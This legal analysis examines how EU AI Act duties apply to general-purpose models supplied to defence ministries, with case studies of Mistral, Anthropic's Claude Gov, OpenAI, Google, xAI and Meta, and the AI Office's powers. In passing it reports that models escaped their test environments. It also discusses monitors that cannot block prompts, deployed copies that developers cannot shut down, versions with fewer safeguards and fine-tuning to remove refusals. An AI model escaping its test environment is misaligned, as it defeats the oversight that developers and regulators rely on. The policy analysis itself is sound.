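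OpenAI's definition of systemic risk could make conventional weapons hard to add as a further risk. The definition, which OpenAI uses for both EU law and a Californian law on advanced AI, covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The word "including" leaves room for other cases, but a single-incident figure suits pandemics and large cyberattacks better than small drones. An armed group could kill hundreds of people over a year without killing 50 at once. The Code has no such figure, so a provider that treated the figure as a minimum could miss a risk that the Code covers.

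Even a named risk does not always get thorough testing. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but it is still developing an approach to manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. It also points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A developer could make the same argument about missile guidance, but it would be much less convincing for small drones, whose parts are on general sale.

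When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it did not list harmful manipulation among the risks covered, but it had added it by July 2026. A developer can therefore extend its list within months, although the Code already names this risk. Anthropic also says it studies risks outside its frameworks, such as discrimination, child safety and election integrity. Conventional weapons are not on that list either, but the company appears to have published its drone and targeting tests after it last updated the page containing the list.

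More broadly, developers commit to very little searching for previously unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most providers scored near zero on commitments to identify such risks, and that their frameworks mostly kept to fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. The assessment dates from December 2025, eight months before the Commission could enforce the duties, so practice may have improved. METR's sample shows what a commitment could look like. An earlier version, based on the Code's third draft, also included open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without a fixed list of dangers.

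Signatories may still have considered conventional weapons without saying so publicly. They send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, which must treat them as confidential under Article 78 of the Act. In these documents, a company could identify a risk that its public summary omits, or explain why it decided that drone guidance was not a systemic risk.

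## Defence partnerships of model developers, case by case

Developers and armed forces publish little about their contracts with each other. Mistral AI is the clearest test case for the EU rules because it is French, sells its models to businesses across the EU, and works with both a European defence ministry and a European arms maker. The large US developers' defence work is mainly for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

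### Mistral and the French armed forces ministry

AMIAD, the AI agency of France's Ministère des Armées, signed a memorandum of understanding with Mistral in March 2025, according to a ministry communiqué. The ministry and Mistral signed a framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, as LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* reported. The agreement runs for three years, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*.

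Under Mistral's framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry, the company's models, software and services are available to the armed forces, all the ministry's departments and three public bodies. These bodies are the atomic energy commission (CEA), the aerospace research office (ONERA) and the navy's hydrographic service (SHOM). Mistral will install its products on French infrastructure and fine-tune models on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Possible uses include transcription, translation and document analysis. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, which relays a French magazine's report, says the parties did not disclose the price. It is also unclear whether the contract forbids any military uses.

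Mistral was selling general-purpose models in the EU before it signed the agreement, so it has the Article 53 duties for them whatever the ministry does. On the literal reading of Article 2(3), the agreement does not change those duties. The governments' reading would not help Mistral much either, because a model supplied to all three public bodies does not have an exclusively military purpose. SHOM also draws charts for merchant ships, ONERA works on civil aircraft and the CEA does research on solar power.

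The fine-tuning is harder to classify. A ministry that hires a contractor to tune weights it controls is probably the modifier. Here, however, the contractor is Mistral, the original developer, and the original developer's later training counts as part of the same model. Mistral therefore probably remains responsible for the versions it tunes. If the ministry's own engineers tune a copy, they are very unlikely to reach the one-third threshold.

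If Mistral is responsible, its documentation must cover the defence version. Its public summary of training content should also mention the defence data, at least in general terms. This may not be very awkward, because the legislators wanted the summary to be broad rather than technically detailed and to protect confidential business information. A line saying that the model was also trained on French military documents might be enough.

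### Does Mistral's model carry systemic risk?

Mistral signed the whole Code, including the safety chapter. Pleias, which makes small models, also signed all of it, so signing the Code does not mean that a company has a model with systemic risk.

Mistral has not published the training compute of Mistral Large 3, which it released in December 2025. The model has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token. By the Commission's simple formula, counting only the parameters in use, its training would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 41 trillion tokens, more than twice the number Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

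An estimate based on the hardware gives a different result. Mistral said it trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If they have the same peak speed as the H100 and run at half of it, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 11 weeks, a plausible length for a training run. The model could therefore be on either side of the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which is a better guide than either estimate. It is unclear which of Mistral's models the ministry uses.

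Whether the model has systemic risk matters because of the CEA, whose military division designs France's nuclear warheads. If it does, Mistral must assess whether the model could enable nuclear attacks or accidents, taking account of versions with fewer safeguards. If the model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, Mistral has no such duty under the Act, even for a version that the CEA can use.

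There is no public evidence that the warhead designers use Mistral's models. If they did, France would have its best argument under the opening sentence of Article 2(3), because few things are more central to national security than a nuclear deterrent. A court could reasonably excuse Mistral from telling the AI Office what the designers' version can do while still requiring it to test the commercial model.

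### The ministry's own platform

The ministry also runs generative AI without partnering with a developer. In December 2024 it opened GenIAl, a platform on its internal network with a chat assistant and tools for translation and summaries. An in-house team runs the platform on open-weight models and regularly replaces them. By the end of 2025 GenIAl had more than 100,000 users, and it was unclear whether the ministry would add Mistral's proprietary models, according to LeMagIT.

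The developers of those open-weight models remain their providers if they placed the models on the EU market, although they may not know that the French army uses them. The ministry does not become a provider by running the models for its own staff.

LeMagIT describes GenIAl's uses as fairly generic and administrative, so the tool itself may fall partly within the Act. Translating an intercepted message clearly serves a defence purpose, but it is much less clear that sorting applications for a civilian job in the ministry does. In *B.K.*, the Court of Justice treated the armed forces' administration as work to which EU rules normally apply.

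### Mistral, Helsing and other European projects

Helsing is a European defence company that makes strike drones used in Ukraine and electronic warfare software for the Eurofighter jet. It announced a partnership with Mistral on 10 February 2025, at the Paris AI summit. According to Helsing's press release (2025), their joint work focuses on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written or spoken instructions into actions for a machine, such as a change of course. Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) says the models should help defence platforms understand their surroundings, communicate with operators and make rapid decisions.

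Any drone or aircraft system that Helsing sells only to armed forces is outside the Act. Whether the model inside it is general-purpose depends on how the companies build it. A model that produces only steering commands would probably not meet the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, because it generates neither language nor images. It would look much more like one if it could also talk to its operators and discuss other subjects.

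Engineers often make models of this kind by training an existing language model further. If Mistral does this to one of its commercial models, the result is probably another version of that model. If Helsing does the training with Mistral's weights, Helsing is a modifier and would almost certainly use less than one third of the original model's training compute. If the two companies train a new model together and supply it only to armed forces, its status depends on both the military exclusion and the market test. Until they supply it to anyone, the research exclusion in Article 2(8) keeps it outside the Act.

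Of the known cases, this one also comes closest to what the Code calls "capabilities to control physical systems", because a vision-language-action model could steer a drone itself. But under the Code, that matters only if the model has systemic risk.

Mistral also does research with AMIAD on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). Embedded systems run on small computers inside equipment, so some of these models may be too small or narrow to count as general-purpose. Mistral signed an aeronautics agreement with Airbus in May 2026, and the companies extended it to cybersecurity in November, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). Airbus makes airliners and military aircraft, so the supply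 has both civilian and military purposes and Mistral's duties continue.

France also sought European funding for Arcadia, a military command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran. The bid failed because the project seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). EU funding would not have changed the legal position of Mistral's models under the Act, which has no separate rule for publicly funded defence projects.

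The European Defence Fund pays for military AI elsewhere. Tech Policy Press mentions FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN and also sells IndraMind, a product for defence operations and civil infrastructure. The Act would cover IndraMind as a mixed-purpose system, whichever model it uses. If another company developed that model, that company would keep its own duties under the Act.

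### What Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon

The best-documented arrangement is between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because they went to court over it. The main source is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partners' platforms. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude.

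Claude Gov has fewer safeguards than commercial Claude. The commercial version has filters that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Once a model runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model, or shut it down. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train and supply a new model. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before use, without Anthropic's supervision.

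The usage policy for the Pentagon is therefore only a contract term. As of January 2026, it was looser than the commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the order as requiring models "free from usage policy constraints".

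Anthropic banned the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable, so that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It banned their use for mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that, to the company's knowledge, the bans had not affected a single government mission.

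The Pentagon saw the bans as a private company's attempt to control military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive defence contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

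Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. The results so far conflict:

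- On 27 August, the federal court in San Francisco ruled mainly for Anthropic. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had called a contract "very close" the day after the formal designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.
- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks, and that the company's good intentions did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

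The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not extend to the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

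On 18 November the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

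### Anthropic's duties in the EU

None of this changes Anthropic's position under the AI Act. The company sells Claude in the EU and treats its leading models as carrying systemic risk, so it has the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The opening sentence of Article 2(3) does not help it, because its defence customer is not a Member State.

It is less certain whether the duties cover Claude Gov. If Anthropic makes it from the same pre-training run as a commercial Claude model, which seems likely, the two are versions of one model under the Guidelines, and Anthropic would have to consider at least how a leak of Claude Gov could affect the EU. If Anthropic pre-trains Claude Gov separately and never offers it in the EU, the duties do not cover it.

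Claude Gov might not count as an exclusively military product, because in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply it to all three branches of the US government, including the courts and civilian agencies.

The risks named in the Code overlap little with the issues in dispute. The Code does not name autonomous weapons as such or mass surveillance, though a provider could identify surveillance in its search for further risks. It does name cyber offence, and Anthropic's usage policy allows the Pentagon to use Claude for that.

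The surveillance ban protects Americans, but the same policy permits the analysis of foreign intelligence, which may include messages from people in the EU. Mass surveillance of Europeans by a foreign army could threaten fundamental rights in the Union. That alone would not make the risk systemic, and the Act does not require a developer to forbid such use by contract. A ban that Anthropic cannot enforce would also count for little as a safeguard under the Code.

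The Washington judges accepted that built-in restrictions can make a model a security risk for a military customer, while the Code asks developers to build restrictions in. A developer can satisfy both legal systems by supplying different versions of a model, as Anthropic did, but the least restricted version then goes to the customer whose use the developer cannot see.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

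The Pentagon signed similar agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements supply models to a government outside the EU, but all three companies also sell their leading models to ordinary customers in the EU. Those models are far above the compute threshold, so the companies have the full duties. The same uncertainty applies to their Pentagon versions as to Claude Gov.

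OpenAI announced a further agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement reflected principles against mass domestic surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safety measures "safety theater", and he later apologised for the memo's tone. He had a commercial interest in criticising a competitor's contract. Still, a contract that allows every lawful use adds protection only where its other terms are stricter than the law, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI's are.

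OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and its Gemini models were the first on GenAI.mil when the Pentagon opened the platform that December. Unlike OpenAI and Google, xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter.

In November 2025, Google announced a contract with NATO's communications and information agency to provide cloud services on a closed network for a training and analysis centre in Poland. Google can run Gemini on such networks, but it is unclear whether NATO bought Gemini. If NATO did, Google supplied the model in the EU and would have the duties for that version too.

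NATO is not a Member State, so it would have more difficulty than France relying on the first sentence of Article 2(3). But it could argue that its members have entrusted it with part of their national security.

### Meta's open weights

Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, so Meta can supply an army without a contract. Its usage terms forbid military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. In September 2025 it extended the exception to allies including France, Germany and Italy, and to NATO and EU institutions. Each government runs the model on its own computers and can tune it as it likes, and Meta cannot see the result.

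The largest Llama 3.1 model is presumed to carry systemic risk because of its training compute, so it cannot use the open-source exemption. Meta reported training the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's formula. Smaller Llama models may not qualify for the exemption either, because Meta's licence restricts use by very large companies as well as dangerous uses. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply. Because Meta did not sign the Code, it will have to convince the AI Office that its own method of assessing the model is adequate, including for copies that others have fine-tuned to remove refusals.

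Meta's licence for Llama 4 denies people and companies based in the EU the rights to its models that process images. Meta probably remains the provider there, because the restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the model. If the licence clearly excluded the EU, a company that built Llama 4 into a product there would be the provider instead. It is unclear whether Meta's offer to European governments lifted the restriction for them.

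### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Where it runs and who can tune it | Known limits on use | Base model in the EU | Model duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and the French ministry | French infrastructure; Mistral tunes it, and the ministry may too | Not public | On sale; systemic risk unclear | Article 53 applies; Article 55 depends on the model |
| Open-weight models on GenIAl | The ministry's network; the ministry | Depends on each licence | Depends on the model | Stay with each original developer that placed its model on the EU market |
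| Mistral and Helsing | Not public | Not public | Mistral's commercial models are on sale | Apply to the commercial models; unsettled for a joint model |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | US government systems; Anthropic trains new versions but cannot change installed ones | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | On sale, with systemic risk | Both Articles apply to Claude; unsettled for Claude Gov |
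| OpenAI, Google and xAI with the Pentagon | US government systems; tuning terms not public | "Any lawful use" is the Pentagon's standard clause; OpenAI cites further principles | On sale, with systemic risk | Both Articles apply to the commercial models; unsettled for government versions |
| Google and NATO | A closed network; tuning terms not public | Not public | On sale, with systemic risk | Both Articles apply, and cover NATO's version if it includes Gemini |
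| Meta and allied governments | The customer's computers; the customer | Military use allowed for approved governments | Llama 3.1 available, the largest with systemic risk | Both Articles apply to the largest Llama 3.1 model, with a deadline of August 2027 |

In every case where the developer sells a model commercially in the EU, the duties for that model clearly apply, and having a defence customer does not change them. The finished military products, such as Helsing's drones, are clearly outside the Act. Models trained only to steer or to recognise targets are also outside it, because they are not general-purpose.

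The unsettled cases all involve a version made for one military customer. How the rules apply to Claude Gov depends on whether it shares a pre-training run with a model sold in the EU, which Anthropic could disclose. For Mistral's work on French defence data, it depends on how the Commission treats an original developer that tunes its own model for a customer. Mistral's partnership with Helsing is the arrangement most likely to produce a general-purpose model outside Chapter V, but only if the two companies train a new model from scratch and supply it to armed forces alone, and a court extends the military exclusion to models.

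## What the AI Office can see and enforce when the user is a defence ministry

The AI Office's powers to investigate general-purpose models apply only to providers, so it cannot use them to question a ministry that merely buys a model. Even when a developer clearly has duties for a model, what the AI Office learns about its military use depends on what the developer knows and can share under secrecy laws.

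The AI Office gets most of its information from companies that signed the Code's safety chapter and have a model with systemic risk. A developer of a less capable model sends no Model Report and has no duty to monitor use or report incidents. If Mistral's models are below the systemic-risk threshold, the AI Office may receive nothing about the French army's use of them unless it asks.

### Military use in the Model Report

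Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks. Measure 7.1 of the Code's safety chapter requires the report to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used". The glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", so an army's use counts. The signatory must also explain its assumptions about how customers will build the model into AI systems.

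The Code does not specify how detailed the description of use must be, and it allows the detail to vary with the risk. A developer could probably comply with one sentence saying that a defence ministry does translation and planning with a version of the model that refuses fewer requests.

The developer must also state in the report whether outside actors influenced its decision to go ahead with the model. This should include any pressure from a ministry to release the model despite the doubts of the developer's own staff.

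Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. A material change in use is one example of such grounds, but a change of use does not automatically require an update. Suppose a ministry bought a model to translate documents and now plans to use it for cyber operations. The developer would need to update the report if its justification relied on the ministry's peaceful use, but the justification might still hold if the developer had already assumed that skilled attackers would use the model without safeguards.

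A developer normally sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, but the update can cover only the changes and uses it knows about. If the developer changes such a model itself, it must finish the risk assessment and update the report before supplying the new version on the EU market. The AI Office is therefore more likely to learn that a developer has tuned a version for an army than to learn what the army does with it.

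### What a developer may withhold

The Code has different redaction rules for different documents:

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing systemic risk | Within five business days of its approval | Nothing |
| Model Report | By the time the model is placed on the market | Whatever national security laws binding the developer require it to withhold |
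| Serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whatever other Union law requires it to withhold |
| Documentation of how AI systems use the model | On request | No redaction rule, but it need only cover what the developer knows |

The exception for Model Reports in Measure 7.7 refers to "national security laws to which Signatories are subject". This wording is not limited to the laws of EU Member States, so an American developer can rely on American secrecy law. US officials could then decide what the AI Office reads about a model sold in Europe.

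The exception applies only when a law requires the redaction. A confidentiality clause in a contract would not be enough, although a ministry can often get the same result by classifying the contract. The Code does not require the developer to state which law it is relying on, so the AI Office may find it hard to tell whether a redaction was legally required.

For incident reports, the Code mentions only Union law, not American secrecy law. Union law includes Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a Member State withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The difference from the rule on Model Reports may be an accident of drafting, because an incident report is at least as likely to contain military secrets. If American criminal law conflicted with the voluntary Code, an American company would surely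 obey the criminal law.

### Whose secrets the confidentiality rules protect

Once the AI Office has the information, it must treat it as confidential under Article 78 of the Act. According to recital 167, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone who applies the Act is meant to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, public and national security interests, and classified information, among other things. The exact limits depend on the wording of Article 78.

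Confidentiality keeps information from the public, but not from the officials who handle it. An army that has told only a few cleared officers about a cyber tool will hardly want to tell a Commission department, or the outside experts the Commission can appoint to test models. Ministries will therefore still want redactions, however well the AI Office protects its files.

### Monitoring a model on a closed network

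Signatories must monitor their models after release, but Measure 3.5 requires only "appropriate" monitoring. It lists methods they must consider, such as collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and gathering information about breaches of the model's terms of use. A signatory without logs from a classified network is therefore not automatically in breach of the measure.

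What the developer can see depends on how it supplies the model. If the ministry sends requests to the developer's servers, the developer can keep logs unless the contract forbids it. If the model runs on the ministry's servers, the developer sees only what the ministry chooses to report. Anthropic is in much the same position with the Pentagon. It cannot read prompts or see the risk scores its own monitor produces.

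If a contract lets the customer use a model for any lawful purpose, the developer also has few breaches to record, because it imposes few restrictions on the customer.

The Code is stricter when a developer builds its own model into a product, because the developer must then monitor the model as part of that product. The Code makes no exception for a developer that sells its own chat assistant to an army. The developer could argue that Article 2(3) excludes the assistant if the army uses it only for defence. But the monitoring duty concerns the model, so on a literal reading the duty would continue, and the developer would have to negotiate some access to information.

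The signatories recognise in recital (e) that cooperation with customers may involve agreements to share information while protecting sensitive details. For example, a ministry could tell the developer that the model invented a map reference in three of 200 reports, without revealing which operation the reports concerned. That would help the developer find a fault that may also affect other customers. The Act does not oblige a ministry to make such an agreement.

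### Whether a death in a military operation is a serious incident

Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first report on each type of incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

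The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must report a reasonably suspected link as well as an established one. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

Suppose a European army uses a targeting aid that runs on a commercial model with systemic risk. The model correctly identifies an enemy command post, and the strike kills the soldiers inside. Article 3(49) requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, but here the system did what the army wanted, so it would be a strain to call this an incident.

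Suppose the model misreads an intercepted message, an officer approves the target, and a family dies. The malfunction indirectly led to a death, as the definition describes, but it is unclear whether a system that the Act excludes can be the "AI system" in that definition.

The developer could argue that it cannot, because the targeting aid is outside the Act. But the reporting duty falls on the model's provider, which Article 2(3), read literally, does not exempt. The definition of an AI system that Osborne Clarke reproduces also has no exception for military systems, so a system excluded from the Act is still an AI system.

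The purpose of reporting supports the wider reading. Signatories investigate incidents to improve their risk assessments, and a model that misreads messages for an army may also misread them for an ambulance service. Taken to its limit, though, this reading has odd results. Article 3(49) is not limited to events in the EU, so if Claude Gov counts as a version of a commercial Claude model, Anthropic might have to report malfunctions that killed people in American operations to the AI Office. A court could avoid this by requiring some connection with systemic risk in the EU. A developer that did not report the family's deaths would have a reasonable defence, because the law is unclear.

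The developer may never learn what happened. Measure 9.1 requires it to review police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, so it would most likely find out from a newspaper article. It would then have to report what it knew and record any gaps. The Code also requires a root cause analysis that includes the inputs and outputs involved, but these would be on the ministry's network.

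If thieves stole a model's weights from a ministry's server, the Code would treat the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, whatever the ministry used the model for. The Code goes further than the Act here, because Article 3(49) covers such breaches only if they cause one of the harms it lists. If an army's malware spread to a European hospital and someone died, the harm would be civilian, but the developer could still argue that the army's cyber tool was a system the Act excludes.

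### The Commission's powers

**Information.** Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documentation and any other information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* makes no exception for national secrets, so the AI Office could ask for a passage that a developer had removed from its Model Report. If the secret belonged to a Member State, that state could invoke Article 346 of the Treaty and the opening sentence of the Act's Article 2(3). A developer protecting an American secret could not rely on either, but the Commission might not think the dispute worth having.

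The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Commission to test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, so governments whose ministries use the model may have a say before testing begins, but they have no veto.

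The provider, not its customer, has to give the AI Office access to a model. This is simple for a commercial model, but if the developer trained a version on a ministry's classified data, the only copy may be on the ministry's servers, and the developer may have no right to let anyone access it.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. The Commission can also ask for mitigation if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, or ask the provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The list does not include a simple order to comply with Article 55, so a developer that had failed to assess a defence version would more probably face an evaluation or a fine first.

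The Commission would find it hard to recall a model from an army. The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems, and recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can switch off access to its own servers, but it usually cannot disable a copy on a closed network. A Member State would also object that switching off its army's software affects national security. The Commission could more easily stop further sales to civilian customers.

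Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure it has requested, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider therefore has a good defence against a fine for failing to report a secret use it could not have known about, but a weaker one if it deliberately avoided finding out.

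### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice and formal powers as a fallback if dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler is more likely to be right because his firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

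Mondaq describes questions on safety and monitoring, as well as a set on copyright and training data that went to more than 30 companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but described the subject as safety and security. The Commission had not named the companies, and the requests did not mean that it had found a breach.

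The Commission took a sharper tone after models escaped their test environments. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the escapes.

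None of these accounts mentions defence use, and none reports a fine, a recall or a formal evaluation. The questions about monitoring could still have touched on defence indirectly, because a developer that answered them fully would have to explain that it cannot monitor copies on a customer's closed network, even without naming the customer.

The AI Office could also learn of hidden uses through its reporting channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. People who work with a model provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about the model's provider, and a defence contractor might qualify. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. An engineer with a security clearance would take a serious risk by using the whistleblower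 tool, because the EU's whistleblower directive does not override rules on classified information.

### Whether the duties are hollow

A sceptic can argue that these duties achieve little when the user is an army. The developer does not know what the ministry does with the model, may have to keep secret anything it learns, and can dispute whether a death is reportable. The AI Office cannot inspect the ministry's copy and would struggle to recall it. It also has limited staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. So the office will probably spend its time on commercial models.

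The AI Office can learn what a model can do without watching the ministry use it. If a model can find flaws in power station software, tests on the developer's own copy will show it. The Model Report must compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. It must also include the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to the version of that model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already treated as safe. The Commission can run its own tests if it doubts the results.

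This reply is convincing for cyber offence and CBRN weapons, where the danger depends largely on what a model can do and every signatory has to test for it. It is less convincing for drone guidance, which developers have to test for only if they have identified it as a systemic risk. It does not help much with targeting either, because a test may show how well a model finds people in photographs but not whether tired officers check its suggestions.

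Tests on the developer's copy can also miss abilities that a model gains when the ministry connects it to other sources, such as radar data and intercepted calls. The Code requires evaluators to match the tools that customers are expected to use, but only for integrations that the developer plans, considers or knows about. If a defence version were the model's most capable version on the EU market for cyber offence, Measure 3.5, read literally, would give outside evaluators access to an army's cyber model. A Member State would almost certainly refuse, and it would have a strong argument under the first sentence of Article 2(3).

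The AI Office therefore has little oversight of how a defence ministry uses a model, but considerable oversight of what the model can do. It could narrow this gap by asking every signatory whether it supplies any public body with a version that has fewer safeguards, and what tests it ran on that version. Signatories could answer without naming the ministry or describing an operation, so secrecy laws would be less likely to stop them.
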